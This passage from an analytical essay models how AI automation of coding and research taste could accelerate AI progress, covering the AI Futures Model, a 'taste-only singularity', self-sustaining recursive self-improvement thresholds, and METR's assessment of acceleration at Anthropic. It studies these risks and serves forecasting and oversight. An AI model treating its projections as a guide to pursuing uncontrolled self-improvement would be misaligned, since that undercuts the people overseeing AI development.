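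The modellers do not claim to know which column is closest to the truth. They give a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. Almost anyone who thinks compute is the limit would accept the low end, and many who think headcount is the limit would accept the high end.

### Thirty times the coders or better taste

The same equations allow a comparison between more coding and better judgement. Take a lab with equal weights on labour and compute, a ρ of −0.155 and a labour exponent of 0.5, and give it 30 times its present coding labour. After the parallelisation penalty, this is worth about 5.5 times as much (30^0.5), and throughput becomes

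[0.5 + 0.5 × 5.5^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155) ≈ 2.2

If taste stays the same, research effort also rises about 2.2 times.

If coding labour stayed the same but every experiment were chosen as well as the best of 1,000 researchers would choose it, taste would be 3.7 times the median, by the survey-based figure in the AI Futures Model. Research effort would also rise 3.7 times, on the same chips. To get that gain from coders alone, the lab would need about 370 times its present coding labour, or about 4,600 times if ρ is −0.4. With both the 30-fold gain in coding and the 3.7-fold gain in taste, research effort would rise about 8.2 times at a ρ of −0.155.

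No lab could hire 370 times as many engineers, but by the formula above, a lab would get 370 times the coding labour if AI did about 98% of its coding almost instantly, and 4,600 times if AI did about 99.6%. A lab might well reach 98% before it has AI that chooses experiments as well as its best researcher. The example shows that a given improvement in taste is worth a large increase in coding labour, but it doesn't show which is easier to achieve.

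If the 30-fold gain came entirely from speed, the parallelisation penalty would not apply, and throughput would rise about 4.4 times instead of 2.2. Fast coders could then beat a 3.7-fold improvement in taste even at a ρ of −0.155.

The comparison also depends on letting taste multiply throughput. On the strict compute view, taste runs into the same ceiling as coding.

### The taste-only singularity

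Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which may have better taste and so find better algorithms sooner. The AI Futures modellers ask whether this loop could keep accelerating once AI does all the research. In what they call a "taste-only singularity", each doubling of research speed would take less time than the one before, even if the lab added no chips and its coding got no better.

Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With training compute fixed, a doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^*m*. But ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research effort. The next doubling is therefore quicker if

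m > β

and slower if *m* is below β.

With Eli Lifland's median settings from December 2025, *m* is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. Each doubling of efficiency improves taste by 19%, but the next doubling requires 24% more effort, so it takes about 5% longer. Taste doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In the median case, therefore, improvements in taste alone gradually slow down.

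But *m* and β are close enough that modest changes could reverse the result. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, the doublings got faster. In 17%, they sped up at least as much as in the group's earlier AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the one before.

The value of *m* depends heavily on the taste slope, the modellers' term for how quickly AI moves up the range of human taste as effective compute grows. Nobody had measured the taste of successive models, so the modellers estimated the slope from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. In 2026, after seeing early results from TasteVal, Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. His colleague Brendan Halstead chose 2.69, and Daniel Kokotajlo stayed at 3.

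With Lifland's other December settings unchanged, *m* would overtake β at a slope of about 2.7. The three modellers work together and have seen much the same evidence, but their estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, or almost on it. Jaffe and Sherburn report that 51% of simulations with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings had a taste-only singularity.

The headcount view leads to a similar condition. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If chips for experiments are plentiful, those researchers do 2^λ times as much work, so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, as it does when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.32. But if compute and researchers have equal weight and the supply of compute is fixed, the first doubling of researchers raises throughput by a factor of only about 2^0.25, too little for progress to accelerate, and further doublings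 raise it by less and less. This is why the modellers expect taste rather than headcount to drive any such explosion.

A lab could still progress very quickly without a taste-only singularity, because in practice it would keep buying chips. In the December model's median run, superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrived about five years after coding was fully automated. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. His own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

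At that time, Lifland's median date for an automated coder, an AI system that could replace all of a lab's human coders, was mid-2032. Kokotajlo's was 2030, and he expected an AI researcher as good as the best human in 2031. Their 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. It also made the fastest scenarios less likely, because it accounted for labs having to train a new model before they can benefit from most algorithmic improvements.

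With Kokotajlo's December settings, the model predicts that AI will reach the taste of a median lab researcher at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast. The first stage of the judgement view, in which plentiful code brings only modest gains, could therefore be short, and a lab might never see a clear plateau.

### AI 2027's earlier multipliers

In their April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each stage of automation a single "progress multiplier", the number of weeks a lab would need without AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with it. They also estimated how long people would take to get from each stage to the next without help from AI or additional training compute.

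| Stage | Progress multiplier | Human time to the next stage (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

The first two rows express the judgement view in numbers. A superhuman coder matches the lab's best coder, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the lab to run 30 copies for each human researcher. Adding the best human researcher's judgement speeds up progress another fivefold.

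The later equations would also give a figure of roughly 5 for coders. A 30-fold gain in speed and a 30-fold gain in numbers are together worth about 164 times the labour of one coder (30 × 30^0.5). With equal weights, that multiplies throughput by 7.8 if ρ is −0.155 and by 4.2 if ρ is −0.4. The two forecasts are therefore roughly consistent, but both come from the same small group, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

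At a steady multiplier of 5, the four human years between the first two stages would take almost ten months. The forecast's median was shorter, at about four months, partly because the multiplier would rise towards 25 during that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have excellent judgement, which would leave no gap between the stages. One reason they gave for this chance was that people have often been wrong about which skills would be hard for AI.

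The AI Futures Model replaced these numbers in December 2025 and forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. The forecasters attributed about two years of the change to a smaller speed-up from AI before that point, partly because the old timelines model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find. They attributed another year to adding experiment compute, which the old model had left out. Compute therefore made a considerable difference even for forecasters who put judgement at the centre of their account.

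### Models that leave out taste

Thomas Kwa, the author of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), tried to find out how much of the AI Futures Model's result would survive with only eight parameters. His version treats coding and taste as one kind of work:

Ṡ = [L/(1 − f)]^a × C^c × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour and *f* is the share of all AI research tasks, including planning and choosing experiments, that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks. The exponents *a* and *c* give the returns to labour and compute.

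Kwa's range of values puts *a* between about 0.1 and 0.35. Automating 99% of AI research gives people 100 times as much time for each remaining task, which makes progress between 1.6 and 5 times as fast (100^*a*) if compute stays the same. For a lab with fixed compute, these predictions are almost as modest as those of the strict compute view, though the formula, unlike that view, has no ceiling.

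The model nevertheless predicts more than 99% automation in 2032 and, in most simulations, 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. It can do so because it also assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the average simulation, compute growth raises research output more than labour growth does. A lab could therefore make great progress without any separate improvement in taste, but it would need many more chips.

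Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses and says the whole project took about 15 hours. He deliberately made several assumptions conservative. In his model, AI never does quite all the work, and research taste beyond the human level is left out. If such taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress would be faster than the model predicts. Progress could also be slower than predicted if AI came to do nearly all the coding but stayed poor at choosing what to try. In that case, *f* could stall well short of 99%, and a smooth curve fitted to coding would not predict the stall.

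What looks like a small choice about how tasks combine can also change the prediction for coders alone. METR (2026), in a note published in July, estimated how much more a single researcher gets done by producing more code, using the formula

U = M^h

where *U* is the researcher's overall gain, *M* is how many times as much code they produce, and *h* is the share of their time they used to spend coding. For eight times as much code and half the time, the formula gives √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for the same researcher, because it does not let extra code make up for a lack of anything else. Neither figure tells us how fast a lab's algorithms improve, since both leave out the wait for chips and the quality of the experiments.

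### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask how much AI would have to help research to produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps accelerating without more people or chips. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

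For progress to accelerate in this way, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1

The first quantity is how fast algorithms have improved relative to the research effort behind them. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each grown about threefold a year, so they put this ratio at 1. Unlike Forethought, they count experiment compute as part of research effort, so they do not credit staff with progress that came from buying more computing power.

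The third number is also fairly easy to estimate. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, a 1% increase in training compute goes with an increase of about 0.065 ECI points, and the economists assume that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by the same amount. In the equation's units, the third number is therefore about 6.5.

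There is almost no direct evidence for the middle number. For the product to exceed 1, it must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.154, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The economists estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). Reaching the threshold over the same period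 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

Even 9% is probably too high. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and if the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4%. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort. On the other hand, there may have been a recent rise that the average over 16 points doesn't show. According to the paper, GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

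The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites estimates of total algorithmic progress that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 0.07, below the estimate of 0.09. But effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up. The gap between 0.09 and 0.154 is therefore weak evidence that progress is not yet self-sustaining.

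The economists also describe how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by slightly less than half. Progress would be rapid at first, then slow down as the other process became the bottleneck. On the judgement view, something similar happens if AI can improve only the algorithms it can test with little compute.

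The paper gives a lack of taste as one reason people might remain a bottleneck, but it leaves modelling taste to future work. Its calculation is about better AI in general, so it does not show whether more coders or better choices would bring a lab closer to the threshold.

### What TasteVal's trend would change

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements of AI judgement into both models. They found that since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading AI models has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before that.

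Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model had taste doubling about every eight points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with their own figure and ran 10,000 simulations:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

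The change is so large because the original settings were close to the point where *m* equals β. Relative to general capability, taste now improves about 1.7 times as fast as before, which raises *m* above β in most of the simulations where it had been below.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They rest on assumptions that the benchmark cannot test:

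- The trend since December 2025 continues all the way through the forecast. Its confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling. The slow end of that range is slightly slower than Kokotajlo's original setting, so it would not bring superintelligence any closer.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, above all choosing problems, improve just as quickly as designing and interpreting experiments. If they improve more slowly, the new figures are upper bounds.
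- Taste grows as fast in a leading lab's research as on tasks with one chip and quick, reliable scores.
- The rest of Kokotajlo's settings are right.

The substitution also treats a doubling of the compute multiplier as a doubling of taste in the AI Futures Model. This is reasonable if saving half the compute is like having chips that run twice as fast, as in TasteVal. If it is more like having twice as many chips, the model's exponent of 0.65 means that the doubling raises throughput by at most 57%, and by less if coding also limits experiments. The assumption may matter a lot in a large lab, which runs many experiments at once.

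Jaffe and Sherburn extended the model by Cunningham and his co-authors, adding a second way for better AI to speed up research. In the original, more capable AI researchers do more work on the same chips. In the extended version, they also choose better experiments, so the chips that run them produce more progress. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiment compute about 15% more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151).

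Let *K* be the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and *E* the share that goes to experiments directed by AI. Let γ (gamma) be the gain in an AI researcher's work from one ECI point, which the economists put between 0.15 and 0.3. The condition then amounts to

γK + 0.151E > 0.154

Suppose γ is 0.25. If a fully automated lab splits its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, the left-hand side is 0.20 and progress is self-sustaining. Without the gain in taste, the left-hand side would be 0.125, which is too low for self-sustaining progress. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers and the rest is split equally, the left-hand side is about 0.13 even with the gain in taste, which is also too low.

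The conclusion therefore requires AI to direct all the experiments, including choosing the problems, a skill on which TasteVal provides no evidence. It also requires taste to double as quickly as it has recently. If taste doubled only every 15.7 points, as it did before December 2025, even the fully automated lab in this example would fall just short, at about 0.147. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that the economists' figure for γ excludes any improvement in judgement. Otherwise, the extended version counts that improvement twice.

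## What happened when labs multiplied their coding labour

Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, AI models took over most of the coding at some leading labs, while people still set the research directions. This makes the period a test of the three views, but a rough one, because labs also gained chips, their models' judgement improved along with their coding, and most of the figures come from the labs themselves.

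### How much labour the labs added

Anthropic's Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into its codebase before February 2025, when it released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, as Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*. By then the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

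Claude also became much better at running experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are a poor guide to gains in real training runs, but they can be compared across models because every model started from the same code.

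In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, at which an AI system would also identify the problem to be solved.

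According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July work records. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. The result therefore depends on Claude's assessment of its own role. The index also doesn't measure how much each task contributed to progress. If the 26% of work that Claude led was mainly tuning and debugging, the other 74% could still include nearly all the important decisions.

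OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours than its staff did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

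Both companies therefore added a great deal of labour for running experiments and much less for choosing them. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so these figures do not show how many engineers the agents were equivalent to.

### Doing more and achieving more

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, those using the company's most capable internal model put their gain at around twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

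There are good reasons to discount such figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers itself between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording.

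Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but isn't that important to the project. Anthropic reports a more useful case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes clearly helped, but hardly any manager would have given an engineer four years to make them, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

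Even the answers about value may be too high. In an earlier study in 2025, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In the new survey, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's employees, who know about these errors, reported the smallest gains of any group.

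The survey covers technical workers in general, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so it may not describe a leading lab well. But it shows how an eightfold rise in code can produce a much smaller rise in useful work, even before any shortage of chips or judgement has an effect.

### How fast Anthropic's models improved

Until the autumn of 2026, most estimates of how much all this had sped up AI progress were modest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card, or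 safety document, it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the estimate again on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, METR studied unpublished benchmark scores and training data and interviewed about 15 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

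The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). People outside Anthropic could easily have missed this, because some of the fastest gains came from models it had not released. As thezvi points out, one could argue from the released models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

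METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research but considered that share highly uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

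The timing only partly supports AI as the cause of the faster growth. Growth sped up in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. AI can speed up research by assisting people long before it leads any, but METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Growth can also accelerate without coding agents. Epoch AI dates an earlier, industry-wide acceleration to the start of 2024, about a year before Claude Code appeared.

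METR also cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying they kept other companies from learning how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

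In its own documents, Anthropic is also cautious about a doubling. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors a day later that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. METR was less hesitant about the recent past, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

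These findings concern only Anthropic. OpenAI said its agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but that the overall pace would probably rise less than its figures for code and experiments.

### What the three views would have predicted

The AI Futures Model's throughput equation gives how much faster a lab should progress if only its coding labour grows. The figures below again use equal weights for labour and compute and a parallelisation exponent of 0.5.

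| Coding labour | Speed-up with plentiful chips | Speed-up if ρ = −0.155 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

If AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, the result would fit the two right-hand columns for a lab whose coding labour grew to 8 to 12 times its former level. It would also fit the column for plentiful chips if the real gain in labour was only about threefold. Lines of code are too loose a measure of useful work to rule out either explanation.

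The 1.7 may also be the wrong number to compare, because METR measured how fast capabilities improved, while the equation describes only algorithmic progress. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier improvement came from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If the total doubles while the contribution from larger runs stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. Without AI's 80% share of the increase, the algorithmic contribution would have been 0.7, so AI would have made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast. That is close to the table's figure for plentiful chips and four times the labour.

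A judgement limit can produce the same figures as a compute limit. Labs try their most promising ideas first, so the experiments that extra coders make possible test less promising ones. With eight times the coding labour and plentiful chips, a lab would run 2.8 times as many experiments. If each additional experiment yielded a third as much as the earlier ones, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast (1 + 1.8/3), the same as in a lab that was short of chips.

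Judgement at the labs also improved. On TasteVal, models became much better at directing experiments during the same months, so some of Anthropic's speed-up may have come from better choices rather than more code. METR heard that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, which can include advising them on what to try next. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

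The extra labour may also have contributed more than the pace of progress suggests. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in Lifland's median settings (a β of 0.32), a lab that triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year then needs about 1.4 times as much research effort to keep up that pace, and about 2.8 times as much to double it. Ordinary hiring and new chips would have supplied some of the increase in effort, but the rest of the new labour could have done a lot of useful work that only kept progress from slowing.

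Delay has a similar effect. An improvement that an agent found in September may not affect a model until the next training run, and the public may not see that model for months. Safety pauses can also slow progress for reasons unrelated to labour, chips or judgement. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

The results count against the most extreme versions of each view. If more labour always brought proportionally more progress, eight times the code should have brought far more than a doubling, unless nearly all of the extra code was worthless. If compute could not be replaced at all, as Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate suggested, AI assistance should have added almost nothing without more chips. This inference is weakened by the fact that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, not in experiment compute. And if judgement were so scarce that extra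 coding labour hardly helped, Anthropic's pace should have barely changed while people still chose its directions.

METR also looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that limits on experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic progress would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that compute is the bottleneck, at least at one well-supplied lab. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and warned that it might have missed important ones.

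### Where the queues moved

At Anthropic, work first piled up at code review, because Claude could write changes faster than people could read them. The company now has an automated reviewer check each change as well. When tested on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's public chat service.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across the company. By August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled again. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

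It is unclear which view this supports. Checking code for mistakes is labour, so a lab could hire more people or run more agents to do it. But deciding whether to believe a surprising result is part of research taste, and adding people or agents would help less there.

Changes in hiring at Anthropic show that judgement has become scarcer relative to coding, but not that it limits the pace of progress. Wilmers and colleagues found that a smaller share of the company's openings were for junior technical staff, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over implementation and technical expertise. But any company would look for fewer coders once software wrote most of its code, even if better judgement would add little to its progress.

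Anthropic doubts that weak judgement in its models would stop the acceleration. *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude can do much of this work, which leaves people free to direct far more projects. If setting directions used to take 5% of a researcher's time on each project, someone who did nothing else could direct up to 20 projects at once. But the twentieth idea would probably be worse than the first, and 20 projects need about 20 times as many chips as one. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

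OpenAI's safety restrictions created a small natural experiment on whether chips were scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company limited where researchers could run Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models in Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready, or could prepare them within days. If the lab had been short of people to set up experiments, more of those chips would have stood idle. The figures do not measure the quality of the replacement experiments.

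Counts of experiments could distinguish between the views better than code or benchmark scores can. Suppose a lab used to run 100 experiments a month, ten of which led to an improvement, and then gained many more coders. If headcount had been the limit, it might now run 200 and find 20 improvements. If judgement had been the limit, it might run 200 and find 12. If compute had been the limit, it might run only 110 of the same size and find 11. Readers could tell the last two cases apart only if the lab published the number of experiments as well as successes.

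OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, having risen along with the use of its coding agents. But its supply of compute also grew considerably over that period, so the agents may not have caused the increase. OpenAI did not report how many of the experiments succeeded. METR had access to data on Anthropic's headcount and on which staff were responsible for its progress. Those data could show whether a few people's choices still account for most of the improvement.
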